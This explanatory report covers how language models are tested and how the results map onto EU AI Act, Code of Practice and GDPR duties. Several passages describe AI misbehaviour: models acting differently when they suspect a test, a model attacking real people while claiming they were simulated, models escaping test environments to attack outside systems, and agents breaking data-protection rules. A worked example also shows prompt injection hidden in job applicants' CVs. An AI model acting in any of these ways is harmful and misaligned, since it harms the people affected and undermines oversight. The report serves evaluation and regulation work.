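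The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have affected their results. When they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, they did so 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, and so treated the warning as a possible trick, they respected it 22.8% of the time. The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, and the cases that prompted the wrong guess may have been harder anyway. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that experiments also support the idea that the guesses affected the results. It adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models but a poor guide to the actual rate.

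When a model says it suspects a test, this shows that the test setting was not fully convincing and that the rates measured in it may not carry over to real use. It doesn't show whether the model changed its behaviour, in which direction, or whether it was hiding anything. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so the lack of such a statement doesn't prove that the setting was convincing. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

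A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. During one of AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for judging whether a model is capable of a failure, but OpenAI's results are a reason not to assume that failures are as common in real use as in the test.

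Testers can reduce the problem by making the setting more realistic and checking whether models can tell the difference. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real ones. Testers need to repeat the check for each new model, because newer models may recognise an environment as artificial when earlier ones did not. The privacy tests with invented mailboxes are an obvious place to start, since a mailbox in which half the emails concern one person's secret does not resemble an ordinary office mailbox.

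### Getting the same result again

The Code suggests several ways to demonstrate reproducibility, such as having independent third parties repeat a test, or securely giving the AI Office the test's data, code and methods. Someone who repeats a test of a hosted model may find that the model has changed, because a provider can alter its weights, system prompt or filters without changing its name. Testers can ask for a fixed version, record the dates and settings, and run the same small set of control questions at the start and end of the study. If the control scores differ by more than chance would explain, the other results may come from two different models. A small control set will catch only large changes, and the provider may still update the filters around a fixed version.

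Openly downloadable models have fixed weights, but they can behave differently depending on which company hosts them. One host may compress the weights to save memory, another may cut off long answers, and a third may add its own system prompt. A report should therefore name the host and the numerical precision as well as the model. Testers who run the weights on their own computers avoid most of these differences, but their results may not match what a particular host's customers get.

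Random output is another source of variation. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Always choosing the most probable token reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit, and that order may depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this rounding difference can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

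Repeating a test with the same questions can also give false confidence. A model that always gives the same answers to 100 questions, and gets 90 right, will score 90% every time. As an estimate of how it would do on other questions of the same kind, that score still has a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96%. Testing how well the result generalises requires new questions, because repeating the old ones only measures how consistent the model is.

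### Secret test sets

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Secrecy also prevents a model with internet access from looking up the answers and, in jailbreak tests, helps keep effective attacks from spreading. These are strong reasons for secrecy in a benchmark that will be used to compare models over several years.

The case for publishing the test set is that outsiders can find mistakes, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with the "political activities" requests. If the set is secret, such mistakes could distort the scores for years. Outsiders could not check whether the items match the benchmark's name, whether the judge grades correctly, or whether the organisers favoured a company that pays them. A provider with a bad score would also find it harder to fix the problem or contest the result.

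Much of this conflict disappears if the organisers keep only the items secret. They can publish the rules for writing items, a representative sample, the grading instructions and the judge's measured error rates. They can also give the full set to a regulator or an independent reviewer, as the Code allows for evaluations of systemic-risk models. Before testing begins, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the set, a short code that changes if anyone alters an item. A reviewer can later use the hash to confirm which version the organisers used.

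Even a secret test set becomes less reliable with use, because testing a hosted model exposes the items to its provider. The organisers can replace some of the items in each round and publish the old ones, which lets outsiders check past results without exposing the next test. If they keep some items between rounds, they can also tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the new items.

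## What does EU law require to be tested?

EU law requires only some companies to run the tests described so far, and it sets no passing score for any of them. The duties apply to whoever makes a model, sells a product built on one, or decides how to use personal data, and one company can do all three.

| Who has the duty | Source | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Documents on the model, its training and testing, and its evaluation results | August 2025 |
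| Provider of a systemic-risk model | Article 55 | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider of a system that could foreseeably make sexual images of real people without consent | Article 5, as amended in 2026 | Adequate safeguards against it | December 2026 |
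| Organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Security suited to the risk, with regular testing where appropriate | May 2018 |

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the requirements in the first two rows, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Documents from everyone, tests from a few

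Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to describe how the model was trained and tested and to include the evaluation results. Annex XI adds details such as the model's architecture and the source of its training data. Article 53 doesn't require any particular test, so a provider that never measured how much training text its model repeats has no result to document. Providers of open-source models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

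Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Annex XI requires them to provide the results, the criteria and metrics, and a description of any internal or external red-teaming. Providers can therefore satisfy the Act's wording by having their own staff run the tests. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code.

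Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses, whatever model they run on. The online shop's customer-service assistant would not normally be high-risk. If the shop built a tool on the same model to screen job applicants, that tool would be high-risk, and the shop would have to make sure it met Article 15.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, moved the start of these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The rules apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company's screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years.

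The same amendments created something close to a robustness requirement. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers ordinary image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A recital describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, even when users try to get around them without significant technical changes. A provider probably can't demonstrate this without attacking its own safeguards.

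### What "robustness" and "cybersecurity" leave open

The Act splits what most researchers call robustness into two categories. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that "robustness" in Article 15 means resilience to unintended errors and faults, while resistance to deliberate attack comes under "cybersecurity". A jailbreak benchmark is therefore evidence about cybersecurity in the legal sense. So are tests for extracting training data, because Article 15 lists confidentiality attacks among the threats that a high-risk system must withstand.

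Nolte and colleagues find several gaps that matter to a tester:

- **How robust is robust enough?** One paragraph of Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness and another for systems that are "as resilient as possible". They read the second as spelling out the first, which would make the standard for accidents slightly stricter than the one for attacks.
- **What counts as consistent?** High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but the Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". It also leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. A model with high average accuracy but low worst-case accuracy could look excellent or poor depending on that choice.
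- **Where does cybersecurity end?** An older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, defines the term to include accidents. A certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15, so the two definitions may conflict.
- **Model or system?** Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider should assess each component and combine the results.

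A provider would still need to test the whole system, because results for separate components are hard to combine. A finished product can be safe even if its model fails, as with the shop's restricted database, and components that each pass can fail when used together.

The gap is wider for general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues found no rule requiring these models to be robust against accidents, even those with systemic risk, which must have only "adequate" cybersecurity. EU law therefore does not require a model's provider to carry out the tests with typing errors, rewordings and dialects. The Code narrows this gap a little by listing "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk, but this applies only where unreliability could cause harm on a very large scale. The difference between "adequate" for these models and "appropriate" for high-risk systems is probably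 unintended, since the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both.

Technical standards were supposed to settle many of these questions. Once the Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised", a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards on topics including robustness and cybersecurity by 30 April 2025. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Until a harmonised standard covers those models, their providers can use the Code to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55.

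### Four named risks, and privacy among the examples

Signatories of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* must assess four systemic risks for every systemic-risk model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for instance by making it much easier for an attacker to obtain or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
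- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation** of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

They must also look for other systemic risks. The long list of examples includes privacy and the protection of personal data, along with the environment and non-human welfare. A risk from this list is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

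A provider could argue that memorised phone numbers fail the first condition, because much older and smaller models leak them too. That seems a fair reading of the text. The argument would be weaker for an agent that reads millions of people's mailboxes, or for a model that can profile strangers from their writing, because these harms grow with the model's abilities and number of users. The provider makes the first judgement, and if it decides that privacy is not a systemic risk, it has no commitment under the Code to test for leaks.

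### Testing safeguards under attack

Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, how much a provider must test its safeguards depends on how much its safety argument relies on them. If a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, the provider can show this with capability tests and needs little evidence about its filters. If the model could help but a filter stops it, the provider needs broad and deep tests of that filter, including jailbreaks and attempts to train the refusals away. The tests must take into account whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

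This rule is sensible, and it requires the kind of evidence used in the safety case for a hypothetical assistant. But it sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of red-teaming hours. Testers trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities must at least match the skill of the attackers in the provider's own risk scenarios, so a provider whose scenarios assume less skilled attackers can run easier tests.

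The Code is much more specific about attackers who want to steal a model. Its security measures must protect against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. No similar description exists for jailbreak attackers. Specifying their number, hours and budget would make results from different providers easier to compare.

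Testing continues after release. Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue or suspend evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These commitments provide part of the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked for in 2024, but only for work on systemic risks.

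### When a benchmark score removes a duty

Under the Code, the provider of a "similarly safe or safer" model does not have to get an outside evaluation, give evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model can qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

To qualify, the provider compares the model with a *safe reference model*. This is one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment, or one that reached the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The provider must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

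1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

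Suppose the reference model answers 36% of 400 biology questions correctly and the new model 34%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the tester treats the scores as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the new model scoring about 9 points lower to it scoring about 5 points higher, so the new model could easily be more capable. The Code tells providers to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify how wide.

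The second condition also doesn't detect weak safeguards, because two models with identical biology scores can differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. The third condition is meant to catch such cases, but it covers only differences the provider knows about, and a provider that skips the jailbreak tests may not know about them. The exemption makes sense for a smaller version of an existing model with the same filters, where repeating expensive work would add little, but it makes less sense for a model with similar scores and new safeguards.

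### Where the privacy duties come from

The AI Act leaves data-protection law in place, and most legal duties about personal data come from that law. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk and mentions regular testing of whether they work. This duty falls on the shop as well as the model's provider, because the shop decides what its assistant does with customers' details. If the assistant tells a courier about Ana's epilepsy, the GDPR applies in the same way whether the model is general-purpose or high-risk.

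The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so providers have a strong reason to call their models anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, set out a test for this claim in its Opinion 28/2024. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data cannot pass. For any other model trained on personal data, both of these must be insignificant:

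- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about those people directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that someone would obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

The assessment covers every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. That likelihood depends on cost, time, available technology, what else the person knows, and who can access the model. A model whose weights anyone can download needs stronger evidence than one that only a few employees can query.

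The Board's list of evidence includes how the provider built the model, such as which sources it chose, whether it removed personal details and whether it used a technique like differential privacy. Authorities can also look at audits, code reviews and measures that limit what the model outputs. The tests listed in the opinion cover membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. If the documents don't support the provider's claim, an authority may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

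"Insignificant" has no numerical threshold, which matters given the earlier results on extraction. Even if 3,000 independent prompts bring out no personal data, a product that answers a million prompts a day could still leak personal data nearly 1,000 times a day. A membership test that finds nothing is even weaker evidence if the tester had no comparison models. The Board warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Testing can show fairly convincingly that a model is not anonymous, but to show that it is anonymous, a provider would need to rely heavily on how it prepared the data and trained the model.

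Later developments have mostly concerned whose ability to identify people counts. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. CNIL's guidance from July 2025 accepted that a product with strong enough barriers to extracting personal data might fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it does not, which makes tests of the finished product more important.

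The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are separate from that proposal and did not change the definition. They did extend a permission to process sensitive data, such as health records, to providers of AI models, but only for finding and correcting bias, and under strict conditions. A tester who wants to check whether a model has memorised patients' records therefore needs another legal basis.

### The Commission's powers

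The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office still prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If those aren't enough, it can:

1. demand documents and information (Article 91);
2. evaluate the model, if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92);
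3. require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93);
4. fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101).

A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. It can be fined just for ignoring a request for information, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code when setting the amount.

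The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for source code, weights and the servers that host the model, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. These formal powers go further than the access given in any of the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run.

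Independent experts may carry out the evaluations. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This matters because some of the most experienced evaluators have recently worked with Anthropic or OpenAI. Providers can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

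Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence initially appears to show a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. In a report cited by Lawfare, Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

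### The first requests

The AI Office used its power to demand information within weeks of gaining it, but accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents providers and saw the process at first hand, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama (2026) dates to the last weekend of the month.

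More than 30 companies received requests. Some questions covered copyright and summaries of training data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, others covered how providers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' advice and how they monitor use after release. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. None of these accounts mentions questions about models leaking personal data.

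In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had left test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that formal proceedings could follow in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

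Such a case would raise the question of whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. Some lawyers say it applies only once a model is on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they start to if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Both companies have signed the voluntary Code, which commits them to assessing systemic risks during development too, so the Commission might find it easier to show that they broke the Code than that they broke the law.

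## How are test results matched to legal obligations?

EU law requires "appropriate" cybersecurity, but a test produces a number, such as 6%. To connect the two, somebody has to turn the legal text into a technical requirement, choose a test, score the results, compare the score with a threshold and decide whether the product complies. The law leaves much of this open, so two careful people can start from the same legal article and reach different conclusions.

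### One result, from the article to the conclusion

Suppose the online shop built its tool to screen job applicants and worries that they will hide instructions in their CVs telling the tool to recommend them. A tester writes 400 weak applications, and the tool rejects them all. The tester then adds a different hidden instruction to each one, and the tool recommends 24. The attack success rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 8.3%.

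| Step | The shop's case | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 15 of the AI Act: appropriate cybersecurity | Whether the tool is high-risk, and who its provider is |
| Requirement | The tool ignores instructions hidden in CVs | Which attacks the duty covers |
| Test | 400 applications, one instruction each | How skilled and persistent the attacker is |
| Score | 6% (3.7% to 8.3%) | What counts as a successful attack |
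| Threshold | Perhaps 10%, 5% or 3% | Who sets the limit, and on what grounds |
| Conclusion | Pass, undecided or fail | How much of the duty this one test covers |

The tool passes if the limit is 10%, because even the top of the interval is lower, and fails if the limit is 3%. If the limit is 5%, the test is inconclusive. Article 15 doesn't favor any of these limits, but the shop can argue for one based on the consequences. If 50 applicants try the trick, about three will get a recommendation they don't deserve. That may be tolerable if a person reads every recommended application, but much less so if the tool decides alone.

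The result is evidence that the tool resists one kind of outside interference, but the duty covers more than that. The tester tried each instruction only once, so the 6% is a poor estimate of how often an applicant could succeed by rewriting the instruction and applying again. The test also didn't check whether an attacker can extract other applicants' details, which is also part of cybersecurity, or how the tool handles misspelt CVs, which is part of robustness.

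The same figure would have different legal implications for the provider of the underlying model. If that model is a systemic-risk model, Article 55 requires the provider to carry out and document adversarial testing, and a test can meet that requirement whether 6% or 60% of attacks succeed. The success rate matters for the separate duty to reduce systemic risks, but cheating in job applications is unlikely to be a risk on that scale.

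### Turning the Act into requirements and tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, worked through the AI Act in this way for language models. They started from six ethical principles in one of the Act's recitals: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. Under these they placed 18 technical requirements, and they found benchmarks for 12 of them. These are four of the 12:

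| Legal text | Technical requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 15 and 55 | Robustness and predictability | Knowledge questions with misspellings, dialect or new wording; checks that related answers fit together |
| Articles 15 and 55 | Cyberattack resilience | Handwritten attacks that try to take over or reveal the model's instructions; 14 scenarios in which it must keep to a rule |
| Article 53 | No copyright infringement | The openings of 1,000 passages from copyrighted books, to see whether the model continues them |
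| Article 2 | User privacy protection | Context such as a person's name, to see whether the model supplies their email address |

The first row involves a disputed reading of the law. Guldimann and colleagues apply the robustness requirement to systemic-risk models because Article 55 mentions adversarial testing. Nolte and colleagues found no duty for those models to withstand accidental errors. If Nolte and colleagues are right, a spelling test checks compliance with a duty that providers of systemic-risk models don't have.

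The copyright row pairs a memorisation test with Article 53, which requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The test can't establish whether a provider has such a policy, because a model could recite novels despite a careful policy or recite nothing without one.

Other requirements have no test. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for measuring explainability, and no clear technical definition of corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse what an AI system does. They also tested models on their own, although many of the duties apply to whole systems.

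### What averaging does to the scores

COMPL-AI converts every result to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes simple averages, on the grounds that the Act never ranks one requirement above another. The principle of human oversight produced no requirement for the model itself, so five principles remain. These are the results for the 12 models:

| Model | Average over principles | Average over requirements | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data governance |
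|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Yi 34B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
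| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Smaller models did worse on robustness, but the overall averages show little of the difference. They span only 0.12, partly because every model scored at least 0.96 on both privacy and well-being. Without those two principles, the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B would be 0.19. The ranking also depends on the weighting. Yi 34B ranks above Mixtral when each principle counts equally, but below it when each requirement does. The averages for the three closed models include some figures from official reports and leave out tests that the researchers couldn't run.

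The near-perfect privacy scores offer little reassurance, because Guldimann and colleagues mostly had no access to the training data and had to guess whose details and which books it contained. They call the privacy and copyright benchmarks largely ineffective. Llama 3 70B scores 0.99 in the table, but Cooper and colleagues later got its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, to reproduce almost all of a Harry Potter novel.

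COMPL-AI has no pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues say they can't translate scores into verdicts on compliance until official standards exist. They still conclude that none of the 12 models was fully compliant, mainly because the providers had published too little about training. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since the rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025 and providers may show regulators documents they don't publish.

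ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the tests. *COMPL-AI* warns against directly comparing old and new scores, even on the same benchmark, because the software now grades some answers differently. The team also plans to cover the EU's Code of Practice. The current list includes five benchmarks for robustness and two for resistance to attacks, but none for privacy or copyright.

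The dashboard in *VERA*, which the French bank BNP Paribas built for its own reviews of AI deployments, uses COMPL-AI's requirements. Its headline figure, the Trust Factor, weights cyber resilience at 35%, toxicity at 25%, and privacy and robustness at 20% each. In the published trial, every model scored 0.728 for privacy because the tool scans documents and not the model. Every model also scored 1.000 for robustness because the tool couldn't get the token probabilities it needed and used a simpler check instead.

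The last column below recalculates the Trust Factor with equal weights:

| Model | Cyber resilience | Toxicity | Trust Factor | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 66.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 58.9 | 65.1 |

All four models scored below 70, where the dashboard's green band starts, so they were rated orange. With equal weights, three of them would be rated green and Mistral would fall from first place to third, with no change in the models' behavior. *VERA* describes the bands as policy choices that don't come from the Act, and the scores as technical proxies, not legal conclusions.

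They also tested whether people could read the results. Ten participants, nine of them AI researchers, answered 27 of 60 questions correctly from the raw files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. But only three of the ten could tell from the dashboard how many benchmarks had been run, compared with seven from the raw files. That number matters for a compliance review because a score of 0.8 from one benchmark deserves less trust than the same score from ten.

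### How much of the Code do popular benchmarks cover?

COMPL-AI starts from the law and looks for tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, started from existing tests and looked for the law. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appear in large developers' public reports. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided which of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies each question tests. The Code doesn't say which of these belong to which of its four named risks, so the researchers made that link themselves:

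| Risk | Matching questions | Share of all questions | What most of them test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | False statements and social bias |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use of abilities, and lawlessness |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Alignment with human values, mostly through questions about ethical theories |

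The 88.2% figure far overstates how much of the testing covers manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern persuasion or deception directly. Most of the others are ordinary knowledge questions, which are counted because a wrong answer is a false statement, but getting a historical date wrong doesn't show that a model can manipulate people.

Few questions cover the other three risks, even by this generous count. The judge found 31 questions on hacking ability, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, five on autonomy, and none on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. About 36,000 questions counted towards "lack of performance reliability", but none of the six benchmarks systematically checks whether a small change to the input changes the answer.

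Prandi and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They argue that gaps this large would remain despite the judge's mistakes, which is convincing for the overall pattern but less so for the exact counts in rare categories. If 31 questions in 194,955 concern hacking, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the check can hardly show how many such questions the judge missed.

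The choice of benchmarks probably affected the result more than the judge's errors did. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio's tests, although their survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as using them, and they didn't count confidential evaluations by groups such as METR. Their result therefore shows that a provider can't satisfy the Code with popular public benchmarks alone, but other tests may cover the abilities those benchmarks miss.

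### Testing for unlawful acts directly

A tester can also skip the technical requirement and see whether a model will do something the law forbids. LARA, a free tool released in May 2026, gives an agent a simulated job that it can't complete without breaking a particular provision. Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes ten scenarios, four based on the GDPR and six on the AI Act. In one, a customer-service agent has instructions to sell upgrades to everyone, and an elderly woman writes in, worried by routine messages from her device.

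A second model, the auditor, plays the people the agent deals with and steers the conversation towards a violation. Three judge models are then given the conversation and the text of the provision, and each classifies whether the agent complied. Human reviewers, including lawyers, agreed with 96.7% of the verdicts.

Over more than 3,000 runs, 12 models complied between 7% and 54% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 complied most often, and Mistral's model, the only European one, complied in 12% of runs. In scenarios about practices that the Act bans outright, the models broke the rules in 80% of runs. Every model failed every run of the upgrade scenario and of another in which a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their messages. A blog post by MolTrust (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached 63% compliance by 8 June.

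Aithos says these rates don't predict behaviour in real use. Nobody told the agents to obey the law, and the auditor could read their reasoning and adapt its pressure. That makes LARA more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them is good enough. The publication's title calls a level of compliance unacceptable, although LARA has no threshold for making that judgment. Each model also faced only ten different situations, even though the tool repeated them, so small differences between models may not hold in other scenarios.

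The engagement scenario also shows that matching a test to an obligation depends on how the law is interpreted. The Act bans most AI systems that infer emotions at work. The ban doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system", which the Act defines as a system that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. But the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, which would probably exclude an analysis of written messages. If so, every model failed a test of something this provision doesn't forbid, though data-protection law might still forbid it.

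Aithos points out that liability falls on the organisation that provides or deploys the agent, not on the company that offers the model. A shop that gives its assistant the sales instructions from the first scenario could break the law with any of the 12 models. A model's low score is therefore a warning to the shop, and even if the verdicts behind it are correct, it doesn't show that the model's provider has broken the law.

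### Where thresholds come from

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk by simpler means. Unlike a fixed number, this standard can rise as methods improve. But Uuk, Wisakanto and colleagues point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify or settle competing claims. A provider with an attack success rate of 6% therefore can't tell from either text whether it has met the standard.

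A score can also determine whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, and so who has the duties attached to that category. The Act currently presumes systemic risk from the amount of computation used in training. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability thresholds with safety benchmarks. The study's editors, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), explain that only models above a set level of capability, or intended for high-risk uses, would go through the more rigorous and expensive safety tests.

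This would direct effort to the models most likely to cause harm, and training compute is only a rough measure of that likelihood. However, if a good safety score could keep a very capable model out of the stricter category, the provider might escape the duty to keep testing the safeguards that earned the score. Someone could also train those safeguards away if the weights were public. The editors acknowledge that safety benchmarks are still in development. The study is an outside contribution and doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position, but the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, expects the collection that includes it to inform work on the Act.

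**China's pass marks.** China has chosen numbers. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the English translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), published by a research centre at Georgetown University, the main limits are:

- At least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs must be free of all 31 types of risk that the standard lists.
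- A provider may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must check again after collecting it.

The standard also requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others, so over-blocking is also a failure. For personal information in training data, the standard requires consent instead of setting a numerical limit.

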